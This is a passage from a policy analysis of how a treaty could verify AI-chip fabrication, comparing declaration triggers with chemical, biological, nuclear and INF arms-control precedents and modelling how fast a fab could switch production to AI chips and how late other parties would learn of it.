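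It would also have to remove the exemption for approved designers. Foundries don't have to report chips they make for these companies, which include Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon, so the reports leave out most of the world's AI chips. The exemption makes sense for BIS, which wants to know about unfamiliar customers, but it would make an inventory compiled from the reports nearly useless.

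The rest of the system depends on the foundry and its customer having different interests, which may not be the case under a treaty. TSMC is a private company with no stake in Sophgo's plans, and it could lose far more from US penalties than it could earn from one dishonest customer. It therefore has good reason to report accurately once BIS tells it what to look for. But if a foundry, a designer and an OSAT all answer to a government that wants to hide AI chips, they can agree on the same false figures, and an exchange of information between the foundry and the OSAT would not expose them.

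BIS's rule keeps companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries off the approved lists, because they might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information". In a treaty between the United States and China, each side could raise the same concern about the other's companies, so neither would accept a list of trusted designers drawn up by the other.

A hostile government might also falsify the facts that BIS considers easy to verify. A foundry trying to satisfy BIS has no motive to misstate its node, but a state hiding AI chips does. It might describe a 7 nm line as 28 nm, or keep a second set of wafer records. Inspectors would therefore have to collect the evidence themselves, by taking wafers to examine under a microscope, measuring dies, and comparing the records with deliveries of blank wafers and masks. They would need access to the fab to do this,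 whereas BIS usually doesn't because it can threaten a foundry's business.

The timing also differs. The US presumption applies when a foundry or OSAT ships a chip or transfers it to someone else. But a state that makes AI chips for its own use might store the dies beside the fab, so inspectors would have to count them when the wafers came off the line.

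## How did earlier arms control treaties choose between activity and capability?

Inspectors working under earlier treaties have entered factories whose owners might have reason to mislead them. Before those inspections could begin, negotiators had to decide which factories a state should list. They faced this choice for chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear material and medium-range missiles, and people drafting AI agreements now borrow from the results.

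*Discriminating Triggers for Mandatory Declarations* (Pearson, 1997) separated the trigger, the fact that obliges a state to declare a site, from the information the state must then give about it. The trigger can be based on activity and the information on capability. For example, a state might have to declare a fab because the fab made AI chips last year, and then report its full wafer capacity.

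### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with almost no civilian use. The other two contain chemicals that industry uses more widely. States declare the plants that make scheduled chemicals, and in some cases those that process or consume them. These declarations are based on activity, because a plant is declared when it handles a particular substance.

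On their own, the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals would have left out most of the chemical industry. Reactors used to make pesticides or medicines can often make a weapon agent, or one of its ingredients, after some refitting. Private companies had also helped make chemical weapons in some countries. The negotiators wanted to prevent a repeat, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. The treaty therefore also covers a group called "other chemical production facilities".

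The Chemical Weapons Convention uses past production to decide which sites making organic chemicals outside the treaty's schedules must be declared. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, a state lists a site if it synthesised more than a set amount of these chemicals in the previous calendar year. A lower amount applies to chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in sarin and mustard gas. Sites that made only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. Although the rule measures activity, the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain that its purpose is to identify facilities capable of producing warfare agents or their precursors. A United Nations background document likewise describes the declared sites as "capable of manufacturing chemical weapons or related materials".

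The negotiators used last year's production as evidence of what a plant could make. A company knows how many tonnes it produced, but it could argue for years about whether its reactors were "capable" of making sarin. The drawback is that this trigger misses a plant with very suitable equipment that stood idle all year, and includes a huge plant that can make only one harmless product. The US export rule on advanced fabs, section 744.23, also misses suitable plants that are idle.

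The resulting list had 4,617 sites in 80 states at the end of 2024, according to the OPCW (2025), which carries out the treaty's inspections. These sites made up 84 per cent of all the industrial facilities that states had to declare. Of the 4,441 that were open to inspection, inspectors visited 137 during the year. At that rate they would need about 32 years to see each site once. By comparison, they visited 11 of the 28 facilities that handle Schedule 1 chemicals.

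The treaty also limits how many inspections a country receives each year at these sites and the Schedule 3 plants combined. The maximum is three plus 5 per cent of the sites declared, and never more than 20. In a country with 1,000 sites, each would therefore be inspected at most once every 50 years on average. An inspection normally lasts no more than 24 hours, and the state gets at least 120 hours' notice. Inspectors check in particular that no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and especially that nobody is making one.

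With so few visits to so many sites, member states have argued about which sites matter. A review conference noted that directing inspections towards more relevant sites would be desirable, as the OPCW (2011) recalled when it revised its method for selecting sites. The OPCW had used the earlier method from 2008 to 2011 as an interim measure until states agreed on a definitive one. The revised method was also interim, and the OPCW was still using it to plan inspections for 2022.

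Relevance is hard to judge because a declaration contains so little. It gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and production within broad ranges. It doesn't describe the reactors, their resistance to corrosive chemicals, or how often the operator changes products. The OPCW uses this sort of information to calculate a relevance score for each site. It then divides a country's uninspected sites into three pools by score and draws about 70 per cent of all inspections from the highest-scoring pool.

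The method partly works. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), sites with high scores made up 22 per cent of those open to inspection but 40 per cent of the inspections planned for 2022. Within each pool, however, the score made little difference. In the top pool, sites with low scores were 14 per cent of those available and 25 per cent of those selected, so they were chosen more often than chance would predict. One aim of the method was to target inspections better without asking states for more information, and the OPCW's figures suggest that this approach has limits. A treaty that lists fabs because of what they could make should ask for the facts relevant to that capability from the start, since adding a question later requires many governments to agree.

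Activity declarations have also had problems. Exporting and importing states both report their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and the OPCW compares the two reports. Of the 807 transfers for 2023 that exceeded the declaration threshold, 567 (about 70 per cent) showed discrepancies. Most may have innocent causes, such as companies using different customs codes or recording a shipment in different years. But an inventory of AI chips would also depend on matching exports with imports, and if a few per cent of the chips were unaccounted for, they could be enough to build a large computing cluster.

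Plants that once made chemical weapons are a separate category, for which the negotiators treated past production as lasting evidence of capability. States had to declare them whatever the plants were used for by then, and the treaty's rules in the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* require the name of every company that had operated them since 1946. Fourteen states declared 97 such plants, destroyed 74 and converted 23 to permitted uses. The OPCW was still inspecting converted plants in 2024, when it visited two in Libya.

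None of this helps if a government doesn't declare a plant. Syria amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production facility and four research facilities it had not disclosed. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 questions OPCW staff had raised about its declarations were still open.

### Biological plants and the protocol that failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but does not legally require states to make routine declarations or accept routine inspections. The Ad Hoc Group met 24 times between January 1995 and August 2001 to negotiate a protocol that would add these requirements, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and Biological Arms Control*. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, called for measures that covered "all relevant facilities and activities" and were "as non-intrusive as possible". Much of the argument over triggers, the criteria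 for what states must declare, came from trying to be both comprehensive and non-intrusive.

Production capacity is a poor guide to intentions in biology. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and so can many fermenters that make enzymes or food ingredients. If capacity alone triggered a declaration, states would have to declare a large part of their biotechnology industry.

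In the BWC Ad Hoc Group's draft of February 2000, negotiators tried to narrow down which facilities had to be declared. The entire trigger for "other production facilities" was in square brackets, meaning that they had not agreed on it. It would have covered facilities that, in the previous year, had made microorganisms or similar substances for products such as medicines or diagnostic tests, and had used equipment above a certain size. For fermenters, the proposed threshold was either 30 or 300 litres. Other options used the number of fertilised eggs in which a facility grew viruses (more than 15,000 a year) or the volume of growth medium it used. The draft exempted makers of soap, detergents, food and drink, but negotiators had not agreed whether to exempt pharmaceuticals.

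So even the trigger closest to capacity required some production. A company with a 10,000-litre fermenter that it hadn't used all year would have had nothing to declare under this trigger. Another disputed trigger, which came nearer to a pure test of equipment, covered facilities that had aerosol chambers, in which scientists study how germs behave in air, but only if the facilities also worked with a biological agent or toxin. The proposed minimum chamber size was either 0.1 or 10 cubic metres. In the part on biological defence, the negotiators had not settled whether a "facility" meant rooms that "can be" used for relevant work or rooms that "are" used for it.

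Several governments surveyed their own industries to find out how many sites each trigger would catch. Pearson reports these results for two of them:

| Trigger | Canada (1995) | United Kingdom (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Work with listed germs or toxins | about 750 sites | 90 |
| Genetic engineering | 600 to 700 | 170 |
| Production with microorganisms | 30 | more than 170 |

Canada has about half as many people as Britain, yet it found eight times as many sites under the first trigger and less than a fifth as many under the third. The two governments must have understood the categories very differently. If these had been treaty declarations, each government could have accused the other of leaving sites out.

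The British government considered many of its 170 production sites not relevant enough to declare. Pearson thought that requiring governments to declare every possibly relevant site would be impractical and would make the useful entries hard to find. It would also add little confidence, because no government could be sure that others, or even its own officials, had found all the sites. He wanted declaration triggers that would cover tens of facilities per country instead of hundreds. Combining criteria could reduce the number this far. The Netherlands found six facilities that both produced microorganisms and worked with listed germs or toxins.

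The chairman's compromise text of March 2001 would have required states to declare facilities that made vaccines, microorganisms or biological control agents under specified circumstances, according to *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001). States would have given only general information about certain other facilities that made microbial products for public sale. Inspectors could not have selected those facilities for random visits unless a later review conference allowed it. At the sites inspectors could visit, the host government would have decided how much they saw.

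In *US Policy and the BWC Protocol* (June 2001), Rosenberg blamed American demands for much of this weakening. She chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists and wanted the United States to accept the draft. By her account, US officials had long objected to the criteria for declaring biological defence facilities, and in 2001 they also opposed declaring non-government production facilities. The American biotechnology industry worried most about its proprietary strains of microbes, which a competitor could grow from a tiny sample. The draft met this concern by forbidding sampling on ordinary visits. It also required no significant information about drug plants, except those making licensed vaccines.

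Rosenberg thought the industry was asking for more protection than it needed. Chemists make most drugs by synthesis, so drug factories already count as "other chemical production facilities" under the Chemical Weapons Convention if they produce enough. The companies had accepted declarations under that treaty, and inspectors could take samples. Her argument is persuasive for those factories, but less so for companies whose main asset is a living organism.

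She also explained why it matters to declare legitimate plants, drawing on Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. A government that wants to make biological weapons would prefer to make them in a real vaccine or drug plant, where the equipment and deliveries attract no attention. If inspectors might visit that plant, the government has to use an undeclared site and hide everything there, including equipment that would have raised no suspicion in a declared plant. The argument depends on the declaration covering ordinary plants, which industry and the US government resisted.

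The Acronym Institute (2001) reported that on 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and any further attempt to negotiate one, three days into a session that was supposed to finish the text. Rosenberg had already heard that an American policy review considered the draft too weak to detect violations and too great a risk to defence secrets and commercial information. China had also objected to several parts, including the declaration triggers, according to another Acronym Institute report. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke up without a final declaration.

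By 2001 the chairman had removed most of what industry feared from the protocol, and it failed anyway, so we can't conclude that a capacity trigger destroyed it. But the concessions weakened the case for the protocol. A government could fairly ask why it should open its vaccine plants when a nearby drug plant with bigger fermenters was exempt from visits. Member states have still not settled the matter, and compliance and verification remained on the agenda in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

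### Nuclear plants

The nuclear system comes closest to declaring both activity and capability. Under the standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's member states worked out in the early 1970s, a non-nuclear-weapon state gives the agency design information for each nuclear facility, including its purpose, layout, nominal capacity and the route nuclear material takes through it. The operator keeps accounts of the uranium or plutonium that enters, leaves and remains, and the state reports them. Inspectors use the design information to decide where to measure and which figures would be implausible.

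Enrichment plants show why the IAEA needs both. They use centrifuges to increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, usually to 3 to 5 per cent for power reactors. The same centrifuges can produce weapons-grade uranium, at about 90 per cent, if the operator reconnects them or feeds the product through again. The accounts of a plant that makes reactor fuel would be correct until the day its operator did this. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge technology therefore agreed to give the agency's inspectors unannounced access to the halls where the machines run. Inspectors can examine the pipework and take samples there, as well as check the quantities outside the halls.

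A capability declaration also needs a due date, and the IAEA's first rule set it too late. The rule required states to submit design information for a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material entered it. When an Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare the plant, although construction was well under way. The IAEA had changed the rule in 1992 to require states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it, but Iran did not accept the new version until 2003. In 2007 Iran announced that it was returning to the old rule, which the IAEA maintained it had no right to do alone. Two years later Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, at Fordow.

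A chip treaty would face the same problem, because a fab can be complete for months before it makes a saleable chip. If the duty to declare began with the first AI chip, or even the first wafer, a state could build and equip the whole plant without having to declare it.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been pursuing nuclear weapons at undeclared sites, some of them next to buildings that the IAEA visited regularly. In response, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to join, extended declarations to activities that involve no nuclear material. For example, a state that joins reports where centrifuge rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin at high speed inside a centrifuge, are made and on what scale.

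Here, too, an activity triggers the declaration. A machine shop that could make rotor tubes but makes aircraft parts doesn't have to be declared. But the activity is one step earlier in the chain, so declaring it reveals a growing capability before any uranium is enriched. For AI chips, the equivalent would be to declare the makers of lithography machines or HBM as well as the fabs. The IAEA's experience in Iran suggests that this information is valuable and easily lost. The 2015 nuclear deal let the agency monitor Iran's rotor production directly. Iran ended that access in February 2021, and the IAEA later reported that it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges and rotors the country had made.

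States have never agreed on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, although the Conference on Disarmament adopted a negotiating mandate in 1995. Proposals differ on whether the treaty should cover plants that aren't producing anything. A 2006 US draft would have banned new production but left verification to each country's own intelligence, so nobody would have inspected a closed plant. A 2009 draft by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, would have required states to either disable their production plants or use them only for permitted purposes, with the IAEA verifying both.

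The IAEA calls a facility "closed-down" when work has stopped and the nuclear material has been removed, and "decommissioned" only when the equipment essential to its use has also been removed or disabled. North Korea illustrated the difference. It froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in 1994, with IAEA inspectors watching, then expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and restarted the plants within months. A declaration of output for the years in between would have accurately reported zero, but it would have done little to reassure South Korea, because North Korea could still restart the plants.

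Proposals also differ on how far down the production chain to monitor. A narrow treaty would cover only enrichment plants and the reprocessing plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, since no one can make weapons material in quantity without one or the other. A wider treaty would also follow the material into fuel factories and reactors. The narrow version would cover far fewer sites, but it would not detect a state diverting material after it left the plant.

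### The gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which had been assembled at a plant in Votkinsk. The same plant assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, and both missiles travelled in closed canisters, so American officials feared that SS-20s could leave the plant disguised as SS-25s.

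The treaty made resemblance to a banned missile the trigger for monitoring. Each side could continuously monitor the gates of a plant where the other assembled ballistic missiles with a stage "outwardly similar" to a stage of a banned solid-fuel missile. The Soviet Union had such a plant and the United States didn't, so Soviet inspectors received the right to monitor a former Pershing missile plant at Magna, Utah, instead. Monitoring could last up to 13 years but would end early if both countries stopped this kind of assembly for a year.

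Up to 30 American inspectors lived at Votkinsk from July 1988. They could patrol the fence but could not enter the workshops. At the gate, they weighed and measured vehicles large and heavy enough to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage, using infrared beams among other tools to record length. If the Soviets declared a missile inside, the inspectors could use an X-ray machine called CargoScan to image part of it through the railway wagon and canister. The image showed the dimensions of the upper stages, which differed between the SS-20 and the SS-25 even though their first stages looked alike. Up to eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened.

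The inspectors therefore checked a few physical dimensions that the Soviets could not alter without building a different missile. They didn't need drawings of the SS-25, and the X-ray covered only a section of it, which limited what they learned about a weapon the treaty permitted. But in March 1990, a dispute over CargoScan, the X-ray system, led Soviet officials to send missiles out of the plant without a scan. The governments settled the dispute, and monitoring continued until 2001.

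Resemblance works as a trigger only when negotiators can already describe the threat. Monitoring at the Votkinsk gate was designed around one ballistic missile. The dispute that ended the INF Treaty in 2019 concerned a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, which the gate monitors would not have looked for even if the arrangement had still been in force.

### How chip fabs compare

Negotiators moved furthest towards capability where a plant could switch to the forbidden product with its existing equipment, and an enrichment plant is the clearest case. A 5 nm fab is similar, because most of its machines can make either phone processors or AI chips. The chemical industry is so varied that a typical site is less certain to be convertible, which is one reason so many sites on the OPCW's list turned out to be of little interest. Fabs at a given node are more alike. However, a fab depends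 more on other companies than an enrichment plant does, since its dies are of limited use without HBM and advanced packaging, so a state that listed only its fabs would disclose only part of its capability.

The similarity between permitted and banned products was decisive at Votkinsk, but for chips it varies by product. Inspectors can distinguish phone processors from H100s by measuring the dies on a wafer, because the H100's die is several times larger. A gaming chip is harder to distinguish from an AI processor, because its die may be as large and contain much the same circuits. Two chips on either side of a TPP limit could be identical apart from their clock speed. A treaty modelled on the INF gate inspections would therefore do better to use die area and transistor type than TPP, for the same reason that inspectors relied on the width of a missile stage. It would have to count large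 gaming dies as AI chips or include another way to separate them.

Inspections at the gate would need more work. An SS-20 missile was over 16 metres long, whereas one person can lift a standard carrier for 300-millimetre wafers, which holds 25 of them, enough for about 1,500 dies the size of the H100's. Weighing lorries would be pointless, so inspectors would have to look into the carriers under clean conditions. This could be manageable, because the model fab with 40,000 wafers a month would fill 1,600 carriers, or about 53 a day, and an inspector could identify large dies by looking at the surface of a wafer. Inspectors would still have to make sure that every carrier passed them.

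Chemical sites and Votkinsk were easier to inspect in one respect. At an "other chemical production facility" inspectors look for any Schedule 1 chemical that shouldn't be there, and at Votkinsk they looked for any SS-20. A single example would have been a violation. If a chip treaty allowed states to make AI chips up to a limit, finding one wouldn't prove a violation, and inspectors would need a running account like the one the IAEA keeps for uranium. They could work like the inspectors at Votkinsk only if the treaty banned all new AI chips.

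The number of plants had a less predictable effect. The chemical negotiators accepted thousands of sites, so declarations were short and inspections were rare. In the biological talks, the prospect of hundreds of sites in a single country helped persuade governments to narrow the triggers for declaration. The United States had one plant to monitor at Votkinsk and could keep 30 people at its gate. Advanced fabs, of which there were fewer than 20 in 2024, are closer to the Votkinsk case. The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections that year, enough to visit each of these fabs ten times, and a declaration could describe each fab in far more detail than the OPCW receives about a chemical site. A threshold at 28 nm would cover many more plants and reduce this advantage.

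Because there are fewer chip plants than chemical plants, inspecting each one could also expose more trade secrets. A chemical company's secrets are spread over many sites and products, while much of what TSMC knows about making 3 nm chips is in a handful of buildings. Its process recipes and yields are as valuable to a competitor as a biotechnology company's microbes, and several governments consider them a matter of national security. According to Rosenberg, the chemical industry helped write the confidentiality rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and then accepted inspections. Chipmakers would probably also expect to help write the rules before they let foreign inspectors in.

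## Which declaration gives earlier warning of a rapid build-up?

Inspectors can tell what a fab makes now by examining its wafers, but the other parties to a treaty may worry more about what the fab's government could make after leaving the treaty. Arms control specialists call a rapid build-up after leaving "breakout", and the risk of it is the main reason for declaring capacity as well as output.

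Suppose two states each declare 160,000 AI chips a month. One makes them in a small fab that starts 4,000 wafers a month, all for AI chips. The other makes them in the model fab, which starts 4,000 wafers a month for AI chips and another 36,000 for phone processors. Their output declarations could match for years, so the other parties could not use them to tell the two states apart. If both states left the treaty, the first could make no more chips than before until it built another plant, while the second could in principle produce ten times as many dies.

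Past output is still useful for forecasting how soon a build-up could begin, while capacity indicates how large it could become. A state that already makes AI chips has a working design, a set of masks, memory suppliers, and engineers who know how to make large dies. A phone-chip fab of the same size could eventually make as many AI chips but would need longer to start.

Supporters of output-based declarations argue that AI systems are trained and run on finished chips. *An International Agreement* would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in AI training. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would reach that limit in about seven hours. A state that left the agreement with a large stock of chips could therefore break the limit within a day. If one state had two million H100s and no fab, another with the model fab and no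 stock would need nearly six months to match that number of chips, even if it moved half its wafers to AI chips immediately.

Supporters of declaring by chip performance can also point out that capacity to make AI chips harms nobody if a state never uses it, since the phone processors a fab makes instead are not used to train AI models. But other governments must decide how to protect themselves before they know whether the state will use that capacity. How much time they would have depends mostly on how long a fab takes to switch to AI chips.

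### From phone chips to AI chips

A fab that already makes large AI dies can quickly switch more wafers to them, using the same design and masks, perhaps with duplicate masks for the extra volume. According to the trade publication EMSNow, a wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to make on advanced processes. Final assembly and testing take another 4 to 8 weeks, according to the Electronic Components Industry Association (ECIA). The first additional chips would therefore be ready after about four to six and a half months, if memory and packaging were available.

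A fab that has made only phone processors needs an AI chip design that suits its process. A layout for TSMC's 5 nm process wouldn't work unchanged in a Samsung or Intel fab, and designing a new chip would probably take more than a year. Once it had a design, the fab would still need masks, which might take a month to make.

Then its engineers would have to tune the process. According to EMSNow, perfecting a chip's fabrication and raising its yield and volume takes around 24 weeks, or two passes through a 12-week production line. Large dies are harder to make at high yield than phone processors. Apple's A19 has an area of about 100 square millimetres, while each of the two main dies in Nvidia's Rubin measures 750 to 800 square millimetres, according to PC Gamer's *Apple is no longer the apple of TSMC's eye*.

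A government in a hurry could skip most of the tuning. Companies tune a process before increasing volume because faulty dies cost them money, but a state trying to gain a military lead might accept the waste. The 24-week estimate is reasonable for a company, but a treaty could not safely rely on a government taking that long.

Changing a fab's process takes longer than changing its product. TSMC is moving idle 4 nm capacity to 3 nm because demand for phone chips has fallen. Saleem, in *TSMC Reportedly Converting Its 4nm Node Capacity Into 3nm Chip Production Lines*, relays a Taiwanese report that the conversion takes 6 to 12 months, even though TSMC can reuse 80 to 90 per cent of the machines. The model fab could switch products without such a conversion, because its 5 nm process can already make both.

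At least one plant has reportedly put AI chips ahead of phone chips. Potkin and Zhu (2024), in *AI chip demand forces Huawei to slow smartphone production*, cite people familiar with the matter who said that Huawei used a single facility for its Ascend AI chips and the Kirin processors in its phones. Huawei gave priority to Ascend and slowed production of its Mate 60 phones. Two of the sources said a low yield had held back the facility's output. The report doesn't give the number of wafers that changed use or how long the switch took, so it shows that such a switch is possible but gives little indication of how fast it can happen.

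### Raising the model fab's AI share from 10 to 50 per cent

On 1 January, the model fab's owner moves 16,000 wafers a month from phone processors to accelerators. At 40 working dies per wafer, this will eventually add 640,000 chips a month to the existing 160,000. Each chip is one H100-equivalent.

If a wafer takes three months and packaging takes one, the first additional chips are ready on 1 May. The fab has produced two months' worth by the end of June and eight months' worth by the end of December. The table compares this with a slower line and with a fab of the same size that has made only phone processors but has a suitable AI chip design. All four cases assume that memory and packaging are plentiful.

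| Fab that moves 16,000 wafers a month | First additional chips | Added H100-equivalents after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already makes large dies | 4 months | 1.28 million | 5.12 million |
| Already makes large dies, slowest times quoted above | 6.5 months | None | 3.5 million |
| Phone chips only, tunes the process first | 11 months | None | 640,000 |
| Phone chips only, skips tuning, 30 per cent of dies work | 5 months | 288,000 | 2.02 million |

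The last two rows suggest that a state concerned only with its first year would do better to skip the tuning. It would waste 70 per cent of its dies but have more than three times as many chips after 12 months. The 30 per cent yield is a guess, and the yield of the first large dies might be much lower. But a fab that has made phone processors on the same process for years has already removed many sources of defects.

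A Chinese fab might be slower in every case. 3DTested reports that JP Morgan estimates eight months for SMIC. At that pace, the model fab would add no chips in the first six months and 2.56 million by the end of the year.

The model's figure of 40 chips per wafer may also be too high for newer designs. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that phone companies will use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. If a quarter of these yielded the 700,000 Rubin processors mentioned earlier, each wafer would supply between six and seven. Rubin's two large dies explain part of the gap, and some of the wafers may be for the other chips that a Rubin system needs. A Rubin is much faster than an H100, so a treaty would have to compare the two in TPP.

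The 5.12 million figure depends most on memory supply. With the HBM and packaging available in late 2025, the model fab's owner could have finished only about 260,000 chips a month, 100,000 more than before the switch. That would have added 200,000 usable chips after six months and 800,000 after twelve, and left more than four million unfinished dies in storage.

The memory shortage might ease if memory companies also switched some production from ordinary memory to HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25 per cent fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80 per cent of the year's HBM demand. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so the same wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand. That would still be enough for about 14 million H100s, provided the companies had the equipment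 to stack the memory.

The state would also need somewhere to run the chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site of 5,000 H100s needs 6 megawatts, so another 5.12 million H100s would need about 6 gigawatts. A government could spread the chips over a thousand small sites, but it would have trouble hiding that much construction and electricity use. Harack and colleagues list investment in power infrastructure among the things a state can observe without another state's cooperation.

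### When the other parties would find out

Suppose the state reports honestly and files each report a month after the period ends. Memory and packaging are again plentiful.

| Report | Contents | Date received | Additional chips finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, from the year before | 40,000 wafers a month at 5 nm | Before the switch | None |
| Accelerator wafers started in January | 20,000 instead of 4,000 | End of February | None |
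| Accelerator wafers started, January to March | 60,000 instead of 12,000 | End of April | None |
| Finished AI chips, April to June | 1.76 million instead of 480,000 | End of July | 1.92 million |
| Finished AI chips for the year | 7.04 million instead of 1.92 million | End of the following January | 5.76 million |

The quarterly report for January to March would show the usual 480,000 finished chips, because the additional wafers would still be in the fab. The other parties would learn of the change from the next report, seven months after the switch. With annual reports, they would learn of it after 13 months, or longer if the switch came late in the year. If the owner moved the wafers on 1 September, the first additional chips would be finished the following January, and the annual report that included them would arrive 17 months after the switch, when the fab would already have made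 8.3 million additional chips.

The stage of production that a state reports on matters at least as much as how often it reports. A quarterly report of wafers started would arrive just before the first additional chips were finished. A monthly report of finished chips would arrive at the end of June, two months later.

Counting only finished chips would also hide much of the build-up if memory were short. With the HBM available in late 2025, the report for April to June would show 680,000 chips instead of 480,000, an increase that a government could easily attribute to strong demand. But 1.92 million additional working dies would have left the production line by the end of June. A state that later obtained enough memory could turn this stock into AI chips within weeks.

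The capacity declaration would be available before any of this happened, and its readers could ask for more frequent reports from such a large fab. But the fab's entry would not change when the build-up began, so readers could not detect the build-up from it.

A withdrawal clause might not give the other parties more time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving. The figure is based on how long data centres take to build. The fastest so far took about four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. But the model fab also needs four months to finish its first additional chips. A state could give notice and move the wafers on the same day, and its declarations of finished chips would not change until the treaty no longer applied to it.

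How much warning the other parties need depends on what they could do with it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI development while both keep adding computing capacity. In its example, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years, because it would have more computing capacity. The agreement stops being worthwhile for both sides after 18.9 months, when the time available to respond falls below 6.89 months.

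A report that arrives seven months after a switch would use up more than half of the original 12 months, and one that arrives after two years would come too late. The comparison is rough because the time in Gan's model runs from the start of secret research, whereas a converted fab needs months before it adds any computing capacity. The numbers also come from a scenario, not from measurements of either country. Gan's model includes the cost of monitoring, which would matter for a treaty with frequent reports and inspections. Halving that cost would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, but doubling it would make the agreement unattractive from the start.

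### Fabs with nothing to report and fabs that change for business reasons

An output declaration gives the longest warning for fabs that already make AI chips, because a change is visible when compared with their earlier reports. For a phone-chip fab, the state would have nothing to report until the first AI chips were finished, and the other parties might never have heard of the plant. If its owner skipped the tuning, the first batch would come five months after the decision to make AI chips, and a quarterly report could take up to four more months.

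New fabs pose the same problem. SemiAnalysis said Huawei was starting to run its own fabs while SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips, and it expected Chinese production to increase materially. A capability-based declaration could include these fabs as soon as they had the necessary equipment. The list of declared fabs needn't be long, since TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20 modern fabs, according to Baker, and some of those are unlikely to be advanced enough for AI chips.

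However, no one can tell from a list of capable fabs whether a state is preparing to leave or its companies are following the market. TSMC's recent decisions would look alarming if a government had made them in secret. Chiam and colleagues report that AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm wafers is rising steeply, partly because phone companies are moving to 2 nm or giving up their places. In September 2026, Chen reported that Amazon's chip unit had obtained more 3 nm capacity. These changes have ordinary commercial explanations. An output report would show the rise in AI chips, but it wouldn't prove those explanations either.

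A fab's output can also exceed its declared capacity. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to use more than 100 per cent of its nominal 3 nm capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by sending some layers to other fabs. A state could do the same after leaving a treaty, so an estimate based on one fab's declared capacity might be too low.

Other evidence could help show whether a build-up is intended. A company that moves 16,000 of its 36,000 phone wafers a month to AI chips has to cut supply to its phone customers, who may complain in public. But a state could keep them quiet for a while by buying the phone processors itself or compensating the customers. Large orders for HBM, or new data centres that no cloud company had announced, would then be better evidence of preparation than anything in the fab's capacity declaration.

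### What research on nuclear latency found

Political scientists have studied a similar situation, called nuclear latency, for decades. A country has nuclear latency when it could build nuclear weapons but hasn't. This ability usually comes from having plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Political scientists disagree about whether latency protects a country or creates problems for it.

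In March 1977, Yugoslavia tried to use its nuclear latency to deter an attack. Its reactors and a small plutonium plant near Belgrade gave it the potential to produce material for a bomb. General Ivan Kukoč told other countries that Yugoslavia would build nuclear weapons if attacked, and that whether it had to do so depended on them. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann describes three ways such a position might discourage an attack. The country could threaten to build weapons, as Kukoč did, threaten to retaliate later, once it had built some, or leave its opponents unsure whether it already had them.

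For deterrence to work, the opponent must also believe that it will be safe if it holds back. This is difficult with latency, because the opponent may fear that the country will build the weapons anyway, and may attack before it does. Some scholars doubt that latency brings security, while others think it can replace a finished arsenal. Fuhrmann takes a position between them, arguing that latency can make a country safer under some conditions and cause instability under others.

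Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, tested the competing claims with data on countries' enrichment and reprocessing plants and on their military disputes and negotiations. They found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They therefore expected Iran's latency under the 2015 nuclear deal to do more harm than good to its economy and security. This supports the sceptics, but cause and effect are hard to separate, because a country with dangerous neighbours has more reason to seek latency, and those neighbours might have threatened it anyway.

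The Israeli and American attacks on Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 only weakly support Mehta and Whitlark. Iran had by then enriched uranium far beyond the limits of the 2015 deal, so its opponents were responding to more than the existence of the plants.

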